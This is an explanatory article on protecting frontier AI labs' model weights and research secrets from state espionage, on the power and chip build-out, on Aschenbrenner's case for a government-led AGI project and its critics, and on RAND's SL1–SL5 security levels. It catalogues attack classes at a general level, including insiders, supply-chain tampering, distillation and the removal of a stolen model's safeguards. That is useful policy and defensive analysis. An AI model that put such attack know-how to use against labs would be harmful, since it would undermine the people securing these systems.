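# Security and industrial mobilisation as requirements for frontier AI development

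## What must be protected, what must be built and what governments can do

A frontier laboratory is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known examples in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some analysts argue that these companies cannot protect their work from the intelligence services of hostile states, and that each new generation of models needs power plants, chips and capital on the scale of a war economy. Some conclude from these two claims that governments must join, direct or take over the work. This conclusion is best known from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

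The debate is mostly American, and it starts from the unusual fact that private companies hold much of the technology. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith pointed out that these companies now hold an extraordinary share of strategically important technology. He argued that this gives Chinese intelligence every reason to target them.

### The model and the know-how behind it

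Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. During training, a program runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers build a frontier model. They collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In "pre-training" they feed it to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In "post-training" they refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. At the end the laboratory has a file of numbers, the model's weights, and staff who know how to make a better model next time. A thief might want either the weights or the staff's knowledge,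 but would need quite different methods to steal each.

The file containing the model's weights is the more obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights are valuable because they incorporate all the computing power, data and improvements in method that make training expensive. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $78 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids these expenses and needs only a description of the network's structure, which the weights themselves might reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also remove any restrictions the company had placed on the model's use.

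The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out of its systems. Most employees and customers need only the model's answers, so the company can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. It cannot easily keep the weights offline, because customers use the model over the internet all day.

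Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study that extends the earlier one, include new network designs, ways of cleaning data, post-training techniques and tricks for running a finished model more efficiently. They leave out whatever is already public. These insights exist in code, in documents, in chat messages and in people's heads, often in all of them at once, and some are very small. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. (Google's researchers published it, so nobody had to steal it.)

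Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year from the same chips. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But the method is only useful to someone who also has chips, data and good engineers. A rival state with its own AI industry could use both weights and methods. A criminal gang could run or sell a stolen model but would have little direct use for a training method, though it might find a buyer for one.

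A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without taking either asset, by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. It is cheap and requires only ordinary customer access. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model. It can still help a follower close the gap, and even a perfectly guarded model file would not prevent it.

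### State-level attackers

A state-level threat is an attack by a government's intelligence or military services, with their money, staff, patience and legal powers. RAND's two studies define classes of attacker by the resources behind a single operation, which gives a rough sense of how far a state's resources exceed a criminal group's. RAND drew up these definitions with experts, and they are not measurements of real operations.

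| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major criminal group | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

According to RAND, the most capable states can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match defences to attackers, from amateurs up to leading states' top-priority operations.

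Budgets understate the difference, because a state has usually paid for much of the operation already. In RAND's example, a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an intelligence service that keeps a stock of such flaws can use the same one many times. It can also wait, as most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

Non-state attackers can recruit insiders too. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a criminal syndicate, and specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could carry out several attacks that exploit people and sloppy procedures. States can do more of this recruiting, and for longer. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, Roman Rozhavsky, has said that foreign services now do much of their recruiting online. People have also tried to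 infiltrate laboratories by applying for jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an investor filing in which Anthropic reported job applicants with false identities and warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after hiring. Companies use such filings to list everything that might go wrong, so this is good evidence that the attempts happen but not of how often they succeed.

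Supply chain security also needs to distinguish between software and hardware attacks. Attackers can slip malicious code into the free software that AI developers build on, and the RAND specialists rated this as feasible across the whole range of attackers. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long-standing presence on the ground, which a state is far more likely to have.

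A government also has legal powers. It can give its hackers legal cover, intercept traffic on its own networks and compel others to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a supplier or an employee with family in China may face demands that no criminal could make. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and warns that a laboratory would find it significantly harder to protect itself in a country whose own intelligence services target domestic companies.

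RAND's experts agreed fairly well on what weaker attackers can do, but much less on what the strongest can do. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. If that is right, counting publicly known incidents will underestimate the threat, and outsiders will have to trust some claims about it from people who cannot show their evidence.

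### Chips, buildings, electricity and money

Training and running frontier models takes chips, data centres to hold them, electricity and capital. A cluster is a large group of AI chips that trains or runs models together, usually inside one data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts buildings within roughly ten kilometres of each other as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network links the chips inside them, so a data centre is not always a single cluster.

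Because chips differ in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from late 2025, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that year, took about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the trend at the time continued, the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million.

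The usual measure of a data centre's size, however, is the electricity it can draw, and the unit that now matters is the gigawatt (a billion watts). A typical nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt (Mueller, 2021, *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?*, US Department of Energy). An average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so a constant gigawatt would supply about 830,000 homes.

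Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's full Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would use about as much electricity as Seattle and cost $32 billion to build and equip. The site covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Construction was due to take about two years.

In a model of a typical American facility, Epoch AI put the yearly cost of owning and operating one gigawatt of computing equipment at about $8.5 billion, including the cost of capital. The figure rises to $13 billion if the chips stay useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Epoch AI's inputs imply that electricity accounts for only roughly $600 million a year, or about 7 per cent of the total. A company that can afford the chips can therefore afford the power, and the difficulty is getting enough of it to one place. Ostrovsky reports that waits for grid connections have held companies back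 and that many have responded by installing gas turbines on site.

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the trend lasts until 2030, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts, Ostrovsky writes; all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

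Figures like these are why people speak of industrial mobilisation, which means directing a large share of a country's capital, energy, factories and labour to one goal. The phrase recalls wartime government orders, such as the United States' halt to civilian car production in 1942 so that the factories could make weapons. Market demand can also mobilise an economy, and so far it has mainly been demand that has done so for AI. Epoch AI expected investment in AI data centres by the end of 2027 to rival the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Companies and their investors are paying for most of the AI investment, whereas governments paid for both earlier projects.

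Security and industrial mobilisation also conflict. A gigawatt site brings in thousands of construction workers from many firms, and vetting them all is hard. The site also can't be hidden, because its cooling equipment is visible from space. A spy who knows the location can work out which contractors and suppliers to approach, though the location alone does not give access to the model weights.

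### What governments can do

Governments have a range of ways to get involved, and they differ mainly in how much the company still decides for itself.

| Role | What the government does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and land | Approves construction and power lines, or leases public land | Everything about its models |
| Security advice | Shares intelligence about attackers and helps to test defences | Whether to follow the advice |
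| Contracts | Pays for models or services and attaches conditions | Whether to sell on those terms |
| Regulation | Sets binding rules for a whole industry | How to comply, and what to build within the rules |
| Compulsory orders | Directs a particular company to supply something or to put an order first | Whatever the order does not cover |
| Joint venture | Contributes money, sites or staff in return for a share of control | Its part of the shared decisions |
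| Ownership | Takes over the company and appoints its managers | Nothing of its own accord |

The last row is nationalisation in the strict sense. People often also use the word for the two rows above it, which makes it hard to tell what they are proposing. The order of the table is only approximate, because a contract can constrain a company more than a weak regulation does if the company depends on the government as a customer.

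Security advice is already routine in the United States. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation against American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In December the NSA said it was working with the laboratories against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The agency gave no details of the work in its statement. Former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

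### Three questions

Three questions help show what a theft, a construction project or a law adds to the argument for government involvement: whether the security or industrial requirement is real, whether companies can meet it alone, and what government role follows.

Whether a requirement applies depends partly on what someone is trying to achieve. A laboratory that worries only about criminals does not need defences against a thousand intelligence officers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what each degree of protection would take, but deliberately leave it to others to decide which laboratories should worry about more than criminals. The same is true of electricity. Ostrovsky writes that training a single frontier model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, but only a company or country that means to stay on the trend would need that much.

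Companies may well need government help more for security than for power. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably generate enough power, since companies willing to pay for the chips will also pay for electricity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe shielded buildings, staff vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel for the strongest levels of protection, and they conclude that some of the measures they list might be impossible without government help.

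But "help" could mean almost any of the government roles in the table. A company that needs the state to vet its employees needs a security agency's cooperation, which is far less than state ownership. An argument for a larger role has to show both that smaller ones would fail and that the government would do the job better. The second can't be assumed, since RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several American intelligence agencies as well as Google and Microsoft.

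## Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for a government-led project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about where AI was heading and what the United States should do about it. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts on Philipp Dubach's website, he has said that OpenAI dismissed him that spring after he shared a security memo with its board. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the specifics.

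The essay uses three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. An "intelligence explosion" is the rapid passage from AGI to superintelligence that might occur once AI systems can do AI research, with each generation speeding up the development of the next.

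Aschenbrenner doesn't set out his case for a government project in formal steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do AI research, and the superintelligence that follows will decide which country is strongest militarily.
2. A rival that steals the leading laboratories' model weights or algorithmic secrets gains most of what they have achieved.
3. China and other states will put their full intelligence resources into stealing them once they understand the stakes.
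4. A private company cannot withstand that effort without a government's powers and expertise.
5. So the government must take a large part in protecting the work.
6. Superintelligence also needs a lawful chain of command, fast decisions about safety and someone to stabilise the world afterwards, and start-ups cannot provide these.
7. So the government will end up leading the development, and has to.

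Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on his claim about military power. If superintelligence arrives slowly, or if existing defences still work against it, a theft would be serious but the victim would have time to recover. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the prospect of a sudden, decisive lead seriously, but also report doubts about it, including the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might be decisive. Someone who finds that merely possible can still want precautions, though perhaps cheaper ones than he proposed.

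### Why research secrets need protection first

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, because they would be of little use to China without the methods used to produce them. Weights would become critical once a model could do an AI researcher's job, which he thought might happen around 2027. But the laboratories were already developing the methods for building such a model, and spies could steal these years before the model existed. He expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months. He also thought work on protecting weights had to start early, because it would require new hardware, redesigned clusters and years of trial and error.

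He believed the methods then under development would matter more than usual because of what he called the data wall. Developers were running short of fresh text, and he did not think more computing power alone would solve this problem. They would need new techniques, such as reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts) and synthetic data (training material that models produce). He thought a country without these techniques would stall no matter how large its computing clusters were.

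Aschenbrenner estimated that having the secrets was worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He assumed that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, which compounds to 10 times in two years and 100 times in four. The estimate that RAND cites implies nearly the same rate. He guessed that American export controls on Nvidia chips raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold, which is about equal to one year of better methods. If so, the United States was asking its investors to give up hundreds of billions of dollars for export controls that gave it a smaller advantage than the secrets it was letting leak.

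The multiplication is sound, but it measures the value of a two-to-four-year lead. A theft is worth that much only if the thief would otherwise have stayed that far behind, and a rival laboratory can also discover a method independently or work it out from published papers. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, later in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, on a fraction of the leading laboratories' budgets. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* treats R1 as a sign that methods spread through papers and reverse engineering.

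The gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 also looks smaller than the "years" Aschenbrenner expected if American laboratories kept their secrets. A reply to a post in Mo Abu Baker's *Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, scored 162, a score that an American model had first passed in April. At the rate of improvement in methods that Aschenbrenner estimated, six months of progress is worth less than a doubling of computing power.

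A small gap does not rule out theft, since the gap would also be small if Chinese laboratories had stolen the secrets on the schedule he predicted. Distillation of the kind that American agencies warned about in September 2026 could have narrowed it too. The explanation matters for policy because locking down research offices does not prevent rediscovery or distillation.

A secret can be worth keeping even if rivals would eventually discover it. Aschenbrenner's example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly withheld his measurements of graphite. German scientists had only their own mistaken measurement and chose a different material for their reactor research. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed their bomb effort.

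### The stolen automated researcher

The scenario that worried Aschenbrenner most combines both kinds of theft. In it, an American laboratory trains a model that can do AI research, and China steals the weights just before the intelligence explosion begins. China could then run many copies to improve AI and start its own intelligence explosion, which would eliminate the American lead even if Chinese laboratories had been far behind.

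Aschenbrenner thought this would be a disaster for safety as well as for American power. A country with a lead of one or two years could take, say, six extra months to make sure a new system stays under control. With a lead of one or two months, it would feel it had to rush, and so would its rival.

A weakness in the scenario is that a thief needs chips to run the copies. The same LessWrong reply cites *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which China steals the weights of an advanced American model but remains about two months behind because it lacks computing power. Though fictional, the example illustrates why a theft need not wipe out a lead. But Aschenbrenner considered a margin of about two months too thin for safety. He also doubted that a lack of computing power would hold China back for long, because he thought it could build enormous clusters more easily than the United States.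 His worst case therefore assumes that China can build these clusters as well as steal the weights, and export controls on chips would be a second line of defence if the weights got out.

### Why he thinks only a government can protect the work

Aschenbrenner believed that companies could do far more by themselves to protect their secrets. He wrote that thousands of people had access to important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps had the best security of any laboratory, placed itself at the bottom of its own five-step scale. By contrast, trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that the company could vet and monitor them. He thought such measures would probably be enough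 against ordinary economic espionage.

Aschenbrenner thought these measures would not be enough against a state that made the theft its top priority. He wanted data centres, including those that only run finished models, to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in sealed rooms like those governments use for classified material. No one could run code without several people's approval, and the NSA would regularly try to break in.

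Some of this needs powers that companies lack. A government can investigate employees far more intrusively than an employer can, threaten them with prison for leaking secrets, and put armed forces around a building. The NSA and the officials who run security clearances also have long experience with foreign intelligence services.

Aschenbrenner cites one unnamed security expert as evidence that companies would fail without such help. The expert thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme if it made this its top priority, and that reducing the chance to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". The estimate fits RAND's conclusion about the strongest measures, but Aschenbrenner gives no method behind it, so the number is weak evidence.

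Aschenbrenner's own examples also give reason to doubt that a government would succeed. His list of what state hackers and others have achieved includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government and the infiltration of an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. He concedes that the government has an imperfect record but thinks it is still the only institution with the means.

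Even so, protecting AI secrets is a separate job from developing AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that private companies make up a large fraction of the supply chain for bombers and submarines, whose blueprints Aschenbrenner compares to AI secrets. It also proposes protecting the secret information given to a general model, since the model may be of little use for secret work without it, and the government already knows how to guard such information without taking over an industry. This is a good answer for a model that helps to plan a military operation, but a poor one for a model that can do AI research, which is dangerous in a rival's hands even without classified information.

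### The cost of security as a collective-action problem

Some people in the industry object that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner replies with an example in which it slows every laboratory by 10 per cent. He argues that the country would still be better off, because 90 per cent of the speed with the secrets intact is better than full speed with everything stolen. But a company that adopted strict security alone would fall behind its competitors, while the benefit of keeping methods away from China would go to the whole country. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, a collective-action problem in which everyone gains if all accept the slowdown but each does better by leaving it to the others.

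A careful laboratory's security measures may not protect its methods, because if a careless competitor has discovered the same method, China can steal it from that competitor.

Comparing 90 per cent with nothing overstates the case for security, since it assumes that spies take everything without the new measures and nothing with them. Suppose that half of American progress leaks now, and that the measures would reduce this to a quarter. The country would then keep three-quarters of 90 per cent, or 67.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it did nothing. But if the same measures slowed research by 40 per cent, the country would keep only 45 per cent and would do better without them. The argument therefore depends on the size of the slowdown, which Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate. A few basic precautions might slow research by much less than 10 per cent, while moving every researcher into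 a sealed room might slow it by much more.

Aschenbrenner also argued for starting early because he expected the government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thought laboratories that had tightened security in stages would lose less time than those that had to do it all at once.

If the problem is that no company wants to be the first to pay for security, the government could solve it by requiring every frontier laboratory to meet the same security standard, or by paying for the security itself. Neither option requires the laboratories to merge or give up control of their research, so the collective-action argument supports regulation at least as well as it supports a government project.

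### From security to the Project

In *The Project*, a later part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and a government AGI effort to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

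Aschenbrenner allowed that the military might employ the researchers in a government-led project, but he expected something more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies. He called his version unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one. But he expected the government to be "at the helm", so the companies might keep their shareholders but lose control of the most important decisions.

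Security is only one of his reasons. He also thinks that neither a chief executive nor a non-profit board should control a superintelligence. He argues that courts, laws and military officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed the first time they were tested. He seems to mean OpenAI's board dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstating him within five days.

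Aschenbrenner's safety argument begins with the claim that a laboratory can't spend part of its lead on safety unless its competitors slow down too. He thinks regulation would be too slow to help during an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements were ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrived that China had stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government would handle such decisions well, but he thinks start-ups would handle them worse.

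He also expects a dangerous period after superintelligence arrives, in which the United States would need to defend against new weapons and prevent other countries and terrorist groups from building their own. He proposes a close alliance of democracies to develop the technology, and an offer to share its peaceful benefits with countries that agree not to pursue superintelligence. Only governments can make treaties, which supports his case for a government role, but a government can negotiate about a technology without developing it. The United States would need enough control to keep its commitments, which licensing might provide.

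Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) challenges his chain-of-command argument more directly by comparing one centralised project with several competing ones. Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup easier, because it would be closer to the government and would lack competitors with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. Its designers could limit its power, but the people in charge could later remove those limits. Aschenbrenner would answer that the American military could already seize power and that existing institutions have prevented it. They have, but a military is harder to misuse than an AI system that obeys a few people, because it depends on the cooperation of many thousands.

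Aschenbrenner also makes a much stronger claim about security, writing that in some sense "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". He argues that if the United States can't protect the work, it will lose both its lead and any chance of developing the technology safely. This shows at most that good security is essential, not that a government-led project is the only way to get it. He thinks security requires extensive cooperation from the intelligence agencies, tight restrictions on staff, and infrastructure such as physical protection for data centres, but the government could provide all of that to three separate companies.

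Security might be weaker with three projects than with one. Every extra project adds people who could leak secrets and systems that could fail, and if all the projects hold similar secrets, a spy needs to get into only the weakest. A single project could also check one set of software instead of several. Forethought agrees that, other things being equal, a single project would be harder to steal from. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder, before the defences were ready. It might also grow so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects would have.

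Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the ability and a stronger reason to try. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good overall because it would concentrate power. The conclusion about theft is a problem for Aschenbrenner because China is the thief he worries about most. His premises about espionage make a good case for compulsory security standards and close work with the intelligence agencies, but he needs his other arguments to justify the Project, and the one about command is the most disputed.

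### Prediction or recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive. He thinks that officials will create the Project, whether or not it is a good idea, once they understand what superintelligence is, and that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories may well trigger it. This would protect the forecast from some of the objections above, since governments can adopt a policy for bad reasons. But he also recommends the Project, calling it the only sane option and urging the government to start early.

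Aschenbrenner's argument had not done well as a forecast by 21 May 2026, the cutoff date for the evidence reviewed in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. The American government had loosened its controls on chip exports, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. The growth in military contracting, including a $200 million Defense Department contract for Anthropic, gives a little support to his comparison with Boeing. The review is rightly provisional, as some of his deadlines run to 2028 or beyond.

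The researcher Gideon Futerman objects instead that the forecast could help bring about the race it describes. He draws on securitisation theory, from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that. People then tolerate measures they would normally reject. For example, a missile that kills five people may start a war, while diplomats handle a foreign power station whose smoke kills ten people a year across the border. Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner presents AI as a Chinese threat to the American nation, when he could have presented the technology itself as a threat to everyone. He relies on research by Nathan Sears, who studied cases from atomic energy to climate change and found that great powers tended to fail against dangers to all humanity when these were framed mainly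 as matters of national survival.

The idea of a government project did spread. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the firm Gladstone AI, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years and credits Aschenbrenner with taking it into the mainstream. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme of this kind. That is consistent with Futerman's charge but doesn't prove it, because the commission may have had other reasons. The record up to May 2026 also shows that a narrative alone doesn't create a project. Foreign theft was a problem before the essay came out. American prosecutors had already charged a Google employee with taking AI code to benefit companies in China.

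Futerman accepts that laboratories may need better cybersecurity, and thinks governments can promote it through ordinary policy, but he objects to the race. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain a lead so that it can later slow down for safety, but a government that has told its public that national survival depends on winning may find that very hard to do. Forethought has the same worry about a project whose stated purpose is to beat China.

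Futerman has also argued, with Corin Katzke, that the case for a race is self-defeating. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that might motivate a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a state that sees its rival about to win has a strong reason to attack first. The race would also make people more likely to lose control of the technology, and would threaten liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only if it fears that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The remedy for a trust dilemma is a way to check that the other side is holding back. Aschenbrenner could reply that nobody has built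 a reliable one, and that a country with poor security would be badly placed if the other side cheated.

How much trust is possible depends partly on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A month later, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views, gave the impression that Chinese AI companies were beginning to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought much the same of the Chinese leadership in 2024, and called this a "saving grace" because it gave American laboratories time to improve their security before the worst attacks began. His critics see the same period as a chance to avoid a race.

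### Should insecure laboratories keep going?

Two other responses accept that the laboratories are insecure but reject his conclusion. In one of them, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called *Hot Take*, Jordan argues that better security might speed up the race to AGI. If anyone could steal a model as soon as a company had trained it, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and few people would pay for it. The incentive to race would be enormous if theft were impossible, because whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else.

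Jordan also supplies the best evidence against this. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI, even though Jordan judged its security too weak to stop a state from stealing its models. The investors seem more likely to have expected to make money despite theft than to have overlooked the risk, since a spy who copies a model does not take away the company's customers. This also weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that none of the investment matters if China can steal the results, at least for commercial returns. Jordan sets misuse aside but says that anyone who worries mainly about it has a much stronger case for security, because terrorists and criminals could use a stolen model with its safeguards removed.

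The other response is to stop advancing until the laboratories are secure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar position soon after the essay appeared. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, he opposed pushing faster towards AGI and named security among the problems that would need fixing before he could change his mind. In December 2026 Harjas made the argument directly in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. Harjas argues that American laboratories justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China, yet cybersecurity start-ups have broken into them within hours. If China steals an automated researcher, the laboratories will lose the lead that was supposed to give them time for safety. Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for America to let them push the frontier until they can keep out a state's hackers.

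In Aschenbrenner's worst case, the United States reaches the edge of superintelligence without adequate security. It could then press ahead and deliver the technology to China, or wait for a security crash programme and risk losing its lead. He wanted to avoid this choice by starting on security in 2024. If the country didn't start in time, his premises give no clear reason to prefer pressing ahead.

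The two sides disagree mostly about time. Mo Abu Baker argues that American laboratories could slow down for about a month without losing their lead if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so together. A month would be enough to fix some careless practices. But if securing model weights against a leading state takes years, as Aschenbrenner believed, a full stop would last much longer than the roughly six-month gap in published models. The United States would then need China to slow down too, or would have to accept falling behind. A weaker form of Harjas's proposal is easier to defend. It would let laboratories keep selling and improving today's models but bar them from training an automated researcher until they can protect it.

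## RAND's five security levels for weights and research secrets

Aschenbrenner quoted a security expert on China's chances of stealing model weights, but the expert gave no method for the estimate. Shortly before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, RAND published a much fuller study of which attackers could steal weights and what it would take to stop them.

### How RAND built the scale

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others included six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND also searched research papers, company reports and news coverage for real attacks.

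RAND and its experts sorted attackers into five classes. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, followed by a competent professional who works alone for several weeks with up to $10,000. The three strongest are criminal groups and insiders, standard state operations, and top-priority state operations. The classes are points on a continuous range, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

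RAND then listed 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. A method made the list if RAND found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of real cases that had never become public.

| Kind of attack | Number of methods | What the attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, both public and secret |
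| Misusing credentials | 4 | Passwords, keys and other logins of real users |
| Breaking access controls | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that checks who may enter |
| Going around access controls | 3 | Wrong settings, spare copies and less secure entrances |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Machine-learning software, or the model's own answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Conversations, signals from equipment, and gaps in isolation |
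| Physical access | 7 | Buildings and devices, up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers' products, code or access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | People whom the attacker bribes, threatens or plants |

The experts scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic defences. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and a score of 5 means it has more than an 80 per cent chance. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain.

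Eight of the 38 attack methods scored 1 for every attacker except states. A company that has only considered criminals may have no defence against these methods.

RAND used the scores to decide where each defence belongs, generally placing it at the first level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of using the method it blocks. This leaves some danger uncovered, because attackers can try again. A method that works one time in ten would score only 1, but ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts improve the odds, and it adjusted the levels after more discussion with the experts.

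The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but much less about spying, break-ins and tampering with suppliers, for which there is little public evidence.

Some of the people involved also had a stake in the report's conclusions. Laboratory staff would have to work under any strict rules, and security companies gain when laboratories spend more on protection. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, co-wrote the report, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary on the company's website. These interests are a reason to treat the scale as informed judgement rather than measurement, though they don't discredit it.

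### From SL1 to SL5

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. The "cyber-capable institutions" in RAND's definitions are mainly intelligence services and state-sponsored hacking groups.

| Level | Definition | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely stop amateur attempts | Encrypted weights, a log of who uses them, two-step logins, software updates within two weeks |
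| SL2 | Can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights on servers and never on laptops, hardware login keys, security tests by outsiders, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | A few central copies of the weights, software that lets staff use them without copying them, two people's approval for changes to sensitive code |
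| SL4 | Can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Physically separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones nearby, about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | Complete isolation from outside networks for weights that are not in commercial use |

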